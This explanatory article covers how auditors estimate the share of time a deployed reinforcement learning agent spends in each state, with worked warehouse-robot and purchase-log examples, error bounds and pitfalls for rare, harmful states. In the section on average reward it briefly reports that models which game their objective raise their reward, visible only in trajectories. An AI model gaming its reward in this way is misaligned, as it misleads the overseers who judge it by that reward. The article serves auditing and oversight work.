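# Auditing how deployed reinforcement learning agents distribute their time across states

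## What it means for an agent to spend its time in a state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Companies use such agents to move goods, drive vehicles and process purchase orders, and developers train language models the same way to carry out tasks with software tools. An auditor judging a deployed agent usually starts from recordings of what it did, to learn how it divides its time, meaning what share of its steps it spends on ordinary work and what share in situations where something expensive or dangerous can happen. The second share is often tiny, but it can account for most of the harm, and the recordings may contain no examples of it.

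### States, actions and trajectories

A robot that carries parcels around a warehouse is in some state at each step, which might consist of its position, its battery charge and whether a person is standing in front of it. It takes an action, such as driving on, stopping or docking at the charger. The environment then moves it to a new state, partly by chance, since a wheel may slip or a worker may step into the aisle. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, possibly at random. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run, and a log is the auditor's collection of trajectories.

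Most of the theory rests on the Markov assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Whether this holds depends mainly on what the state description includes. If the robot's brakes weaken after an hour of heavy loads, the state must include brake temperature as well as position and battery charge. The auditor chooses how finely to describe a state, and the choice matters. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), an audit of purchasing records, counts either 42 or 668 states in the same log, depending on the description.

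### Three versions of occupancy

Occupancy is the share of steps a policy spends in a given state, or spends taking a given action in that state. Researchers use the word for three slightly different quantities.

The long-run average is the share for an agent that keeps running:

d(s) = lim (1/T) Σ P(s_t = s), with the sum over the first T steps and T growing without limit

Here s_t is the state at step t. This version fits a robot that runs continuously, and "occupancy" without a qualifier means this version.

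The discounted version gives early steps more weight than late ones:

d_γ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) treats the discounted and long-run versions as two cases of a single definition, with γ below 1 and γ equal to 1. Training algorithms often discount future reward, so the discounted occupancy fits their theory. It suits most audits poorly because it gives so little weight to later steps. With γ = 0.99, all the steps after the first thousand together have a weight of 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so a fault that develops in the robot's second week barely changes the discounted occupancy.

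The per-episode version fits work that comes in separate runs, each with a fresh start, such as deliveries or customer conversations. It is the expected number of steps in the state during one episode, divided by the expected length of an episode. This can differ from the average of the shares for each episode. Suppose half of the robot's episodes last 10 steps, 5 of them in a blocked aisle, and the other half last 90 steps with no blockage. Blocked aisles then take up 5 steps in every 100, or 5%, but averaging the shares for each episode gives 25%.

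For an accident that ends the episode, the more natural measure is the probability that an episode reaches it. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) defines occupancy this way, for tasks in which each state can occur at only one fixed stage of the episode.

The per-episode and long-run versions are closely related. If a new episode starts whenever one ends, the episodes form a single endless run. Huang (2020) proved in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that this run has exactly one steady state under any given policy, provided that all episodes start in the same way and have a finite average length. An auditor can therefore treat a log of many episodes as one long run if the policy did not change during that time.

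### The flow equation

Every long-run occupancy satisfies a balance condition. The time that the agent spends in a state equals its arrivals into that state, where staying put counts as arriving again:

d(s′) = Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), with the sum over all states s and actions a

The last factor is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. To check the equation by hand, reduce the robot to two states, working and charging. While working, it heads for the charger with probability 0.1 at each step. While charging, it tries to leave with probability 0.5, and the dock releases it in 80% of attempts, so it gets away with probability 0.4 and stays with probability 0.6. The flow equation for charging is then

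d(charging) = 0.1 × d(working) + 0.6 × d(charging)

which gives d(working) = 4 × d(charging). Since the two shares add up to one, the robot works for 80% of its steps and charges for 20%. The equation for working confirms it: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

The discounted version needs an extra term for the starting state:

d_γ(s′) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d_γ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. For a robot that always starts at work, with γ = 0.9, the charging share comes to 16.4%. Over episodes of ten steps that start at work it is 16.0%. Both figures are below 20% because both give extra weight to the period just after the start, when the robot has had little time to reach the charger. An auditor who compares shares from two sources has to make sure that they use the same version.

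*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the linearity of the flow equation to describe all the occupancies possible in a given environment as the solutions of one linear system. An auditor who knows the transition probabilities from an independent source can therefore test a set of reported shares against them. The test is uninformative when the probabilities come from the same log as the shares, because every recorded arrival in a state is also a recorded step in it, so the counts balance automatically, apart from the ends of each trajectory. A state that never appears in the log also balances, since it has zero arrivals and zero visits.

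### What the long-run average assumes

An agent has a single long-run share of time in each state only under certain conditions. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, assume that under every policy they consider, the chain of states converges to one stationary distribution regardless of where it starts. This is reasonable in a theoretical paper, but an auditor has to check whether it holds for the agent being audited.

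If the agent can get from any state to any other, and its average time to return to a state is finite, then the share of time it spends in that state is one divided by the mean return time, as Huang notes. The two-state robot charges for a fifth of its steps, so it returns to charging every five steps on average. If the warehouse has two halls and the robot cannot cross between them, the shares depend on the hall in which it started. If a fall down the stairs destroys the robot, the long-run share of "destroyed" is 100%, which is correct but not useful. The auditor does better to count the replacement robot as a new episode and use the per-episode version.

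The policy and the environment must also stay the same. A log from November does not give the shares for the week before Christmas, when the aisles are full of temporary workers. If the agent keeps learning in use, its policy keeps changing. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) point out in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that a policy which carries memory from one episode to the next has no occupancy that is constant across episodes. The auditor can still count visits in the log, but the result is an average over all the versions of the policy that ran during the recording, and the current version may match none of them.

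Memory within a single episode causes fewer problems. Laroche and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any policy with this kind of memory has a memoryless counterpart with exactly the same occupancy. Their example has one state and two actions, one that stays and one that ends the episode. A policy that stays nine times and then stops makes ten visits in every episode. A policy that stops with probability one in ten at each visit also makes ten on average, but about one in 200 of its episodes has more than fifty visits. So two agents can have identical occupancies and quite different trajectories. If a robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour does more harm than one that blocks it for a second on 3,600 occasions, the auditor has to include the duration of the blockage in the state.

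### What an auditor may hold

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the agent's operator provides. With only the log, the auditor can count visits to each state. These counts describe the logging policy, the policy that produced the log, and are only as accurate as the recording. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, recommends storing the full trajectory of every episode: the model's output, its tool calls, their results, and the reward from each component. This can be difficult in veRL, a library for such training, because the reward function often receives only the final text and the correct answer, so engineers have to extract the tool calls from the text afterwards.

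Often the auditor cares about a different policy, called the target policy, such as the next software version before its release. If the operator also discloses each policy's action probabilities, the auditor can give more weight to logged actions that the target policy is more likely to take than the logging policy, and less weight to those it is less likely to take. This reweighting cannot help with situations that the logging policy never entered.

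A simulator can remove that limit. The auditor can place the simulated robot in front of a pedestrian ten thousand times at no risk to anyone, but the results are only as reliable as the model of the pedestrian. Trials on the real system avoid this problem, but they take time and can cause the harm that the auditor is looking for, so there will be few of them. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) studies an auditor with a fixed log and a limited budget of extra runs, called probes. It directs the probes at state-action pairs that the target policy visits often but the log rarely contains.

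### Why the average reward is no substitute

Operators already track the average reward of their agents, but they cannot work out the occupancy from it. The average reward is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the share of time the agent spends there, and many different sets of shares give the same sum.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step of normal delivery, 0 for idling, and 2 for each step of a shortcut through the area where people eat lunch, because the shortcut gets parcels there faster. A robot that delivers normally for 80% of its steps and idles for the rest has an average reward of 0.8, the same as a robot that delivers normally for 60% of its steps, idles for 30% and takes the shortcut for 10%.

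Training tends to make this worse, because it pushes the agent towards whatever raises the reward. *What Broke & Why* observes that the reward goes up when a model games its objective, so the problem is visible in the trajectories but not in the reward. Methods for estimating average reward can still be used to estimate occupancy, because the occupancy of a state equals the average of an artificial reward that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else.

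### Expected harm

To get from shares of time to harm, the auditor assigns each state a cost c(s), the average damage from one step spent there. Expected harm per step is then

H = Σ d(s) c(s), with the sum over all states

If the damage also depends on the action, the sum runs over state-action pairs. Research on constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises reward while keeping a cost below a limit, uses the same identity. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to compute both expected discounted reward and expected discounted cost from one state-action occupancy.

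The following figures are invented, but the pattern is common.

| State of the robot | Occupancy | Cost per step | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal work | 0.989899 | $0 | $0 |
| Blocking an aisle | 0.01 | $2 | $0.02 |
| Dropping a parcel | 0.0001 | $50 | $0.005 |
| Hitting a worker | 0.000001 | $1,000,000 | $1.00 |

Expected harm is $1.025 per step, and almost 98% of it comes from the state that the robot enters once in a million steps. This conclusion does not depend on the exact cost of an injury, since collisions make up more than half of the expected harm if one costs over $25,000. A working fleet also enters this state often. At one step per second, a single robot enters it every eleven or twelve days, and a hundred robots together enter it more than eight times a day.

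The table also shows that occupancy estimates need to be more precise for more harmful states. An error of 0.001 in occupancy changes expected harm by a fifth of a cent per step for blocked aisles and by $1,000 per step for collisions.

If visits are independent, which consecutive steps of one robot rarely are, about nine in ten logs of 100,000 steps contain no collision. An auditor who multiplies counted shares by costs would then estimate expected harm at about $0.025, roughly a fortieth of the true value. The remaining logs usually contain exactly one collision, which gives a counted share of one in 100,000 and an estimate of about $10, ten times too high. Averaged over many logs, the method gives the right answer, but the auditor has only one, and no log of this length can give an estimate close to the true $1.025.

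## A two-state agent: counting visits in a log

The simplest way to estimate a state's occupancy is to count the logged steps in that state and divide by the length of the log. If the agent has a single long-run share for that state, the estimate approaches it as the log grows. In a log of fixed length, the estimate's accuracy depends on how long the agent tends to stay in one state before moving to another. An agent with two states is enough to show how large this effect can be.

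In this example, a robot is either in normal operation (N) or in a fault (F). At each step in N, it enters F with probability 0.00001. At each step in F, it returns to N with probability 0.01, so a fault lasts 100 steps on average. The auditor has a log of 100,000 steps that starts in N.

### The counted share and its variance

For this robot the flow equation reduces to d(N) × 0.00001 = d(F) × 0.01, which gives

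d(F) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.001

The robot is in a fault for about one step in a thousand, but the faulty steps come in clusters. A cycle averages 100,000 normal steps and 100 faulty ones, so the auditor's log is about as long as one cycle.

Starting in N lowers the average counted share by only a tenth of a percent of its value. The trouble is the spread from one log to the next. Suppose the robot is in F with probability p at one step. At the next step the probability is

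p′ = 0.00001 × (1 − p) + 0.99 × p = 0.00001 + 0.98999 × p

Subtracting the long-run share from both sides gives p′ − d(F) = 0.98999 × (p − d(F)). Each step multiplies the distance from the long-run share by λ = 1 − 0.00001 − 0.01 = 0.98999. λ is the second eigenvalue of the robot's table of transition probabilities (the first is always 1), and 1 − λ is the spectral gap. After 100 steps, about 37% of the original distance remains.

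The correlation between being in F now and being in F k steps later is λ^k. Adding up these correlations over all pairs of steps in a long log of T steps gives the variance of the counted share:

Var ≈ [d(F) (1 − d(F)) / T] × (1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

The part in square brackets is the variance for independent steps. The last factor is how much correlation inflates that variance, here 1.98999 / 0.01001, or about 199. Dividing 100,000 by 199 gives an effective sample size of about 500, the number of independent steps that would estimate the share equally well. The standard deviation of the counted share is 0.0014, which is larger than the share itself. With independent steps it would be 0.0001.

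Kachaiev (2026), in *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, describes a chain that helps to picture λ. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability λ, and otherwise draws a fresh state according to the long-run shares. The robot is exactly such a chain. It makes a fresh draw with probability 0.01001, and that draw lands in F with probability 0.000999, so the product is the entry probability of 0.00001. A log of 100,000 steps contains about 1,000 fresh draws, of which one on average is a fault. The effective sample size is only half the number of draws because some draws last a single step and others several hundred, which adds to the variance.

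### A log without faults

The log starts in N, so it contains no fault if the robot stays in N for all 99,999 transitions. The probability of this is 0.99999^99,999, or about 37%. If the steps were independent, with the same share of faults, the probability of a log with no faults would be 0.999^100,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Another 37% of logs contain one fault, and the remaining 26% contain two or more. Even a log with one fault gives a poor estimate, because fault lengths vary so much. About a tenth of faults last ten steps or fewer, and another tenth last 230 or more. Among logs with at least one fault, the average counted share is about 0.0016, which is more than 50% above the true share.

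An auditor with a fault-free log also can't tell from the standard error that anything is wrong, because the recorded series never varies and the computed error is zero. Even an auditor who somehow knows λ would get the wrong chance of missing F by using the effective sample size, since 500 independent steps would miss F with probability 60%, not 37%. Effective sample size describes the variance of an average, whereas the chance of seeing no faults depends on how many the auditor should expect in the log, which here is one.

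The log is not short by the usual standard either. Researchers commonly judge the length of a run by the chain's mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state depends little on the starting state. Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, define it as the number of steps after which, from any start, the probability of every set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. The robot's mixing time is 138 steps, so the log is more than 700 mixing times long. Even with a short mixing time, however, a robot can take a long time to visit every state.

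### The rule of three

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising evidence on harm from treatments, warns that a clinical trial with no recorded cases of a side effect does not show that the treatment never causes it. The guide recommends reporting an upper limit on the risk. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of no event is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. If p were higher, that chance would be below 5%, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p. The guide advises using this bound for samples of more than 30. Makers of self-driving cars can use the same rule to calculate how many miles without a crash they need to support a claim about the crash rate.

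The rule needs independent trials, and the robot's steps are not independent. If applied to the steps of a fault-free log with n = 100,000, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.00003 on the occupancy of F, about 33 times lower than the true value. Since 37% of logs contain no fault, an auditor who used the rule this way would report a false "95% bound" in at least 37% of audits of this robot.

The rule does work for entries into F. Each step in N is an independent trial with the same probability of entering F. With no entries in almost 100,000 trials, that probability is at most 0.00003 with 95% confidence, and the true value of 0.00001 is below this bound. If the auditor also knows that faults last 100 steps on average, the bound on the occupancy is 0.00003 × 100, or about 0.003. This is three times the true occupancy, which is a good result for a log with no visits to F.

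The weak point is the 100 steps. A fault-free log contains no information about how long faults last, and the bound depends heavily on it:

| Average length of a fault | 95% upper bound on the occupancy of F |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.00003 |
| 100 steps | 0.003 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.23 |
| The fault never ends | 1 |

If all four robots enter F equally often, they are equally likely to produce a fault-free log. The auditor therefore has to learn how long faults last from another source, such as repair records, a test bench where engineers cause faults on purpose, or a timer that restarts the robot. If a timer ends every fault within 200 steps, the bound is 0.006 regardless of the average fault length.

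*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends checking how thoroughly a study looked for side effects and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much for a robot. If a fault freezes the computer that writes the log, no faulty step will appear in it, and a bound of 3/n on entries is useless however large n is. The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, notes that regulators use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that trials never recorded, and that the result can be higher than the true frequency.

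### Error bounds for a log of fixed length

When the log does contain faults, the variance formula describes the typical error of the counted share, but it does not guarantee anything for a particular length. A finite-sample bound does. For the share of steps in one state, the bound that Kachaiev proves is

P(counted share − true share ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2 T ε² (1 − λ) / (1 + λ))

and the same holds for errors in the other direction. This is the classical inequality that Hoeffding proved for independent observations in 1963, with the number of steps T replaced by the effective sample size. The extension to general Markov chains comes from *Hoeffding's lemma for Markov Chains and its applications to statistical learning* (2018), and Kachaiev's contribution is a shorter proof.

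For the robot's log, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the counted share is within 0.061 of the true share, which is useless when the share is 0.001. The bound is this loose because it ignores the variance of a single step, which is only 0.001 for the robot. The factor (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) cannot be improved in general, since Kachaiev notes that no larger factor would be valid for every chain. This is proved by a two-state chain that divides its time equally between its states, where the variance of a single step is 1/4.

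The bound also assumes that the first state is a random draw from the long-run shares. For a log that starts in a known state, Kachaiev's correction multiplies the right-hand side by one over that state's occupancy. The multiplier is 1.001 if the log starts in N and about 1,000 if it starts in F. A log starts in F when, for example, an operator switches on detailed logging only after a fault has begun.

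Hsu and colleagues give a bound that takes account of how rare each state is. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state s satisfies

|counted share − d(s)| ≤ √(8 d(s) (1 − d(s)) ε) + 20 ε

where ε = ln((S/δ) √(2/d_min)) / (T × gap)

Here S is the number of states, d_min is the occupancy of the rarest one, and the gap is one minus the size of the largest eigenvalue other than 1. The bound holds from any starting state. For the robot's 100,000 steps it is 0.16, even weaker than Hoeffding's, but it improves faster as the log grows. To guarantee that the estimated fault share is within 0.0005 of the true value, or half that value, it requires about 71 million steps, while the Hoeffding bound requires about 1.5 billion. At one step per second, the shorter log would take a little over two years to record and the longer one 46 years. Both bounds are cautious, since the variance formula implies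 that about 3 million steps, with some 30 faults among them, would usually be enough.

An auditor who wants the share of each action as well as each state can use a bound from *κ-EXPLORER* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026). The paper splits the error into the error in the state's share, which depends on the spectral gap, and the error in how often the agent chooses each action in that state. Under a fixed policy these choices are independent draws, so the ordinary Hoeffding inequality applies to them without a correction for correlation. The result requires a reversible chain, meaning one that in the long run moves from any state x to any state y as often as from y to x. Every two-state chain is reversible, but the chain for a robot that drives around a one-way loop is not.

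None of these bounds can be computed from the log alone, because they all depend on the spectral gap, and the bound from Hsu and colleagues also depends on the occupancy of the rarest state.

### Estimating the mixing time from one path

One remedy is to estimate the gap from the log too. This is easy for the two-state robot because the gap is the sum of the entry and exit probabilities. The auditor divides the number of entries by the number of steps in N, divides the number of exits by the number of steps in F, and adds the results. If the log contains no faults, the exit probability can't be estimated this way because there are no steps in F to divide by.

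For a reversible chain with more states, Hsu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into shares of all transitions.
2. Divide each of these shares by the square root of the product of the two states' own counted shares.
3. Average the resulting table with its mirror image, so that it becomes symmetric.
4. Find the eigenvalue with the largest size after the first, and subtract that size from 1 to get the gap.

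The gap then gives limits on the mixing time:

(1/gap − 1) × ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/gap) × ln(4/d_min)

For the robot, these limits are about 69 and 830 steps, and the true value of 138 lies between them.

This method becomes inefficient when the gap is small. The conference version of the work, *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015), guarantees a good estimate of the gap only if the path length is on the order of 1/(d_min × gap³). For the robot, that is a billion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The 2017 version reduces this to 1/(d_min × gap) by using the fact that large gaps are easier to estimate accurately than small ones. It estimates the gap from every second state in the path, then every fourth, then every eighth, and so on until the estimate exceeds 0.31, and then converts that estimate back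 into the gap for single steps.

In the robot's case, d_min × gap is 0.000999 × 0.01001 = 0.00001, which is exactly the probability of entering F. The required length is therefore a multiple of 100,000 steps, the average wait for a fault. The log has to be this long because the gap depends on how long faults last, and the auditor has to see several faults to measure that.

No method can avoid the wait. Hsu and colleagues prove this with two chains that behave identically in their common state and differ only in how quickly they leave the rare one. Until the path reaches the rare state, the two chains produce the same data with the same probabilities. If the probability of entering the rare state is q, a path of up to 1/(4q) steps that starts in the common state has at least a 3/4 chance of never reaching the rare one. In that case, any estimator must give the same answer for both chains,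 and the answer will be badly wrong for at least one.

One such twin of the robot enters F with the same probability of 0.00001 but leaves with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, so it spends 9% of its time in faults instead of 0.1%. A fault-free log of 100,000 steps is equally likely from either robot. The check on whether a log is long enough depends on visits to F, and this log has none.

Hsu and colleagues also offer a procedure that computes an interval for the gap, and for each state's occupancy, from the path alone. It first estimates the transition probabilities out of each state, because their error depends only on the number of visits to that state and not on the mixing time. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds a small artificial count to every possible transition. Applied to the fault-free log, this gives an estimated entry probability of 0.000005 and an exit probability of 1/2.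 The estimated occupancy of F is then 0.00001, a hundred times too low, and faults appear to last two steps. The interval around these estimates is infinitely wide, because its formula divides by the number of visits to F, which is zero here. An auditor who reports only the point estimates will miss this uncertainty and conclude that the steps are close to independent. F also enters the calculation only if the auditor lists it as a possible state beforehand. Unlisted states that are absent from the log belong to the missing mass, the total occupancy of all states the log doesn't contain, for which statisticians have separate estimators.

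Most real agents are not reversible. Wolfer (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, avoids assuming reversibility by measuring how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. For each pair of starting states, the method compares the probabilities of where the agent will be after one step, two steps and so on, and records how quickly the largest difference shrinks. The width of the resulting interval depends on the number of visits to the least-visited state, which the auditor can count in the log. Wolfer acknowledges that the interval may be undefined for short trajectories. This happens when the log misses a state altogether.

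### Modes that the agent never leaves

So far every fault has ended. Suppose instead that one robot in ten loads a damaged map soon after it starts and drives on the wrong side of the aisle from then on. The expected occupancy of this mode is close to 10%, but nine robots in ten spend almost 0% of their time in it and the tenth spends almost 100%. Logging the same robot for longer does not bring its share closer to 10%.

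*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) compares the expected occupancy with the occupancy in a limited number of runs. If all runs end up in the same group of states and can move freely within it, the difference disappears in infinitely long runs. If a run can become trapped in one of several groups, the difference can remain however long the run is.

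Whether this matters depends on how harm adds up. If each step in a given state does a fixed amount of harm, the average harm over single runs equals the harm calculated from the expected occupancy. If harm grows faster than in proportion to the time spent in a state, the expected occupancy underestimates it. Santos and colleagues use the sum of the squared shares as an example. With shares of 10% and 90% this sum is 0.82, but each robot spends all its time in one state, which gives a sum of 1. If the auditor pools the logs of K robots and calculates the sum from the pooled shares, the result averages 0.82 + 0.18/K. The excess over 0.82 is inversely proportional to the number of robots and does not depend on the length of their logs.

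Each run is one independent observation, so the auditor should apply the rule of three to runs. The auditor needs 29 robots to have a 95% chance of seeing the damaged map at least once. A single log, even a billion steps long, has a 90% chance of missing it.

Santos and colleagues also tested what happens when every state has a small chance of leading to every other state, so that no run stays trapped forever. The difference vanished in infinitely long runs, but audits rely on finite logs. A robot with a one-in-a-billion chance per step of recovering from the damaged map has a single long-run occupancy in theory, yet a log of 100,000 steps will almost never contain the recovery.

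### Comparing time windows

The usual way to check for changes in the policy or the environment is to cut the log into time windows and compare each state's share of the steps. This works well for common states. For the earlier robot that charges for 20% of its steps, λ is 0.5 and the variance inflation is only 3. With two windows of 10,000 steps, the difference in charging share has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a rise from 20% to 25% is easy to detect.

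For the rare fault, the same comparison produces false alarms of drift if the auditor ignores correlation. Suppose a log of 200,000 steps has no faulty steps in its first half and 200 in its second. A test that assumes independent steps puts the difference at 14 standard deviations, but applying the inflation factor of 199 reduces it to one. The 200 steps probably come from two faults. If nothing has changed, each fault is equally likely to fall in either half, so two faults fall in the same half by chance half of the time. The auditor needs at least six faults, all in the same half, before the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. At the robot's normal rate, six faults take about 600,000 steps.

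When the shares of common states change, an auditor can often find the cause in the log. The policy has changed if the robot now chooses different actions in the same states, and the environment has changed if the same actions in the same states now lead to different results. Both comparisons are possible only for states that appear in both windows.

Some changes do not show up in the log. If the repair time for a fault rises from 100 steps to 10,000 halfway through a fault-free log, the two halves look the same, for the same reason that the robot and its twin do. If the entry probability also rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the second half still has a 37% chance of containing no fault. The choice of windows can also hide a change. If the robot behaves differently every Saturday, weekly windows will look alike because each includes one Saturday.

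An auditor also cannot tell drift from a permanent mode using a single log. A robot that loads a damaged map halfway through its log shows 0% in the first window and 100% in the second, and so does a robot that receives a faulty software update at that point. The auditor can usually tell which happened by checking other robots' logs from the same dates, since an update affects every robot that receives it, while the damaged map affects about one in ten.

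## A purchasing log: how the definition of a state changes the audit

The two-state robot came with a list of its states, but with a real log the auditor has to draw up that list. Different lists can give different audit results from the same log. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Biplab Pal and Santanu Bhattacharya describe one purchasing log in three ways, which makes the effect easy to measure. The log records people and office software, not a learned agent. The agent that Pal and Bhattacharya test is simulated from the log and does whatever most often came next in the past.

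### From purchase orders to states

*BPI Challenge 2019* is a public dataset of purchases by a paint and coatings company that operates from the Netherlands. It contains 251,734 cases and 1,595,923 events. A case is one line of a purchase order, and an event is one occurrence of any of 42 activities, such as recording a delivery or clearing an invoice. The users are 607 people and 20 automated processes.

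The rules depend on the item. For some items the invoice has to follow the goods. For others it may come first but stays blocked until the goods arrive. Some items need no goods receipt, and consignment goods have no invoices in this log. The median case has 5 events and the mean is 6.34, but the longest has 990. A line for a year's rent has 12 goods receipts, and a line for logistics services can have hundreds.

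Pal and Bhattacharya treat the next activity in the log as the action. Their coarsest state is the current activity alone, which gives 42 states. Adding the type of item and whether its invoices must match a goods receipt gives 190. Adding the item's value (in five bins) and whether a person or a program acted gives 668.

### Blind mass

Suppose the auditor wants at least τ observations of a state before relying on any statistic about it. State blind mass is the share of logged steps in states that fall short of this:

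B(τ) = Σ N(s) / n, with the sum over all states s for which N(s) < τ

Here N(s) is the number of logged steps in s, and n is the total number of steps. State-action blind mass applies the same test to each combination of a state and the action that followed:

B_SA(τ) = Σ N(s, a) / n, with the sum over all pairs (s, a) for which N(s, a) < τ

In this second formula, n counts only the steps that have a next action. If a log of 1,000 steps contains state A 900 times, state B 95 times and state C 5 times, its state blind mass is 0.5% at τ = 10 and 10% at τ = 100.

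For the purchasing log the results are:

| States | Pairs in the log | B(200) | B(1,000) | B_SA(200) | B_SA(1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 498 | 0.04% | 0.21% | 0.77% | 3.24% |
| 190 | 1,217 | 0.20% | 2.12% | 1.94% | 6.81% |
| 668 | 3,262 | 1.08% | 4.60% | 4.62% | 12.53% |

Going from 42 to 668 states multiplies the state-action blind mass by six at a threshold of 200 and by almost four at 1,000. The abstract of *The Stochastic Gap* reports an increase from 1.65% to 12.53% in a sentence about refining the state, but both figures are for the 668 states, and the increase comes from raising the threshold from 50 to 1,000.

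Pal and Bhattacharya conclude that the auditor should look at the support for actions, since states can seem well covered when the decisions made in them are not. The point is sound, but part of the gap between state and action coverage is arithmetic. Dividing states by the action taken splits categories, and a split can never increase the number of observations in a step's category. At a fixed threshold, blind mass therefore stays the same or rises with every split.

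### Too much detail and too little

Splitting states by details that have nothing to do with the process has the same effect on the counts. If the auditor divides every state by whether the order number is odd or even, a pair with 1,500 observations becomes two pairs with about 750 each, both below a threshold of 1,000. If the state includes the case number and the position in the case, every step is unique, so blind mass is 100% at any threshold above 1.

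Pal and Bhattacharya regard their figures as lower bounds for agents with richer states, if the added variables matter to the agent's decisions. They warn that irrelevant detail could reduce or distort blind mass. But blind mass can't fall if the new description only splits the old states and the log stays the same. The practical risk is a false alarm, in which the auditor investigates gaps that don't matter.

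A state definition with too little detail breaks the Markov assumption. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which two merged states respond differently to the same action, so the result depends on how the agent reached the merged state. *Promoting Simple Agents* (Bollig, Függer and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences such as AAABBBAAABBB to test how much history a predictor needs. The last three letters always determine the next one, but a predictor that sees only the last two can be right at most two times in three, because AA and BB can each precede either letter.

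For the purchasing log, the obvious costly state is paying for goods that never arrived. Even the 668-state description has no such state. It includes the current activity and whether the invoice must match a goods receipt, but not whether anyone has recorded a receipt earlier in the case. Legitimate and improper payments therefore share a state, and more data won't separate them, but adding a yes-or-no variable for whether a receipt has been recorded would.

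Using the whole history as the state would also separate them, but most states would then be too rare to pass even a modest threshold. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) counts 40,058 distinct histories among 914,988 in a filtered version of this log. The ten most common make up 59% of the total, and the rest occur about nine times each on average. Bollig and colleagues describe the same trade-off for prediction. A short window misses old but important events, while a long one creates more parameters than the data can train.

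An auditor might choose the state description that best predicts the next activity. Weytjens and Weber found that a simple count based on the current activity alone matches or approaches language models with billions of parameters on most of their seven logs. This suggests that a short description is often enough for routine work. But rare activities barely affect accuracy, as Weytjens and Weber point out, so accuracy is a poor guide to which details matter for a rare and expensive mistake.

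### Share of steps and share of cases

To decide which steps an agent could take alone, Pal and Bhattacharya also measure how unpredictable each state is. The entropy of a state is

H(s) = −Σ π̂(a | s) log₂ π̂(a | s), with π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s)

so π̂(a | s) is the share of visits to s after which activity a came next. Four equally likely next activities give an entropy of 2 bits, and a certain next activity gives 0. The simulated agent hands a step to a person if the state has fewer than 50 observations, if its entropy exceeds a chosen limit, or if a score based on the money involved is too high.

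The minimum of 50 observations matters because estimated entropy is misleading in rare states. A state that appears once has only one recorded successor, so its estimated entropy is zero. In the 2015 log of the same series, Weytjens and Weber count 168,344 distinct histories among 201,243, so at least two thirds of the 201,243 occur only once. Single occurrences would produce a low entropy even if the next activity were hard to predict, yet Weytjens and Weber read the log's low entropy of 0.25 bits as a sign that the next activity is highly predictable.

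With a limit of 2 bits, 72.2% of the steps in the 2019 log stay autonomous, but only 49.6% of cases are autonomous from start to finish. With a limit of 1.5 bits, the shares are 53.3% and 7.1%. A single handover makes a case non-autonomous, so the share of autonomous cases depends on how the handovers are spread among cases.

Suppose 100 cases have ten decisions each, and 100 of the 1,000 decisions need a person. The states that need a person can have an occupancy of 10% whether those decisions are spread one per case or fill ten whole cases. No case runs without help in the first arrangement, but 90 do in the second.

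In the purchasing log, most of the jump between the two limits comes from a few busy states. In the part of the log that Pal and Bhattacharya kept for testing, 33 states have an entropy between 1.5 and 2 bits and pass the other checks, so raising the limit to 2 bits removes the handovers at all of them. These states account for only 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases pass through at least one. Most involve creating an order line, recording a goods receipt or recording an invoice.

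Repetition has the opposite pattern. The same activity occurs twice in a row in 15.7% of transitions, but only 6.3% of cases contain any such repeat, so affected cases average about 13 repeats each. An auditor needs both figures, because the share of transitions alone would make repetition look widespread and the share of cases alone would hide how much work it creates.

Laroche and colleagues construct a memoryless counterpart for a policy, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the occupancy of the state-action pair divided by the occupancy of the state. Pal and Bhattacharya compute this ratio from the log as N(s, a)/N(s). If the state is just the current activity, an agent that follows these ratios spends the same share of its steps on each activity as in the log. But it doesn't keep count of the receipts, so it may stop after three or continue to thirty when a year's rent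 takes 12.

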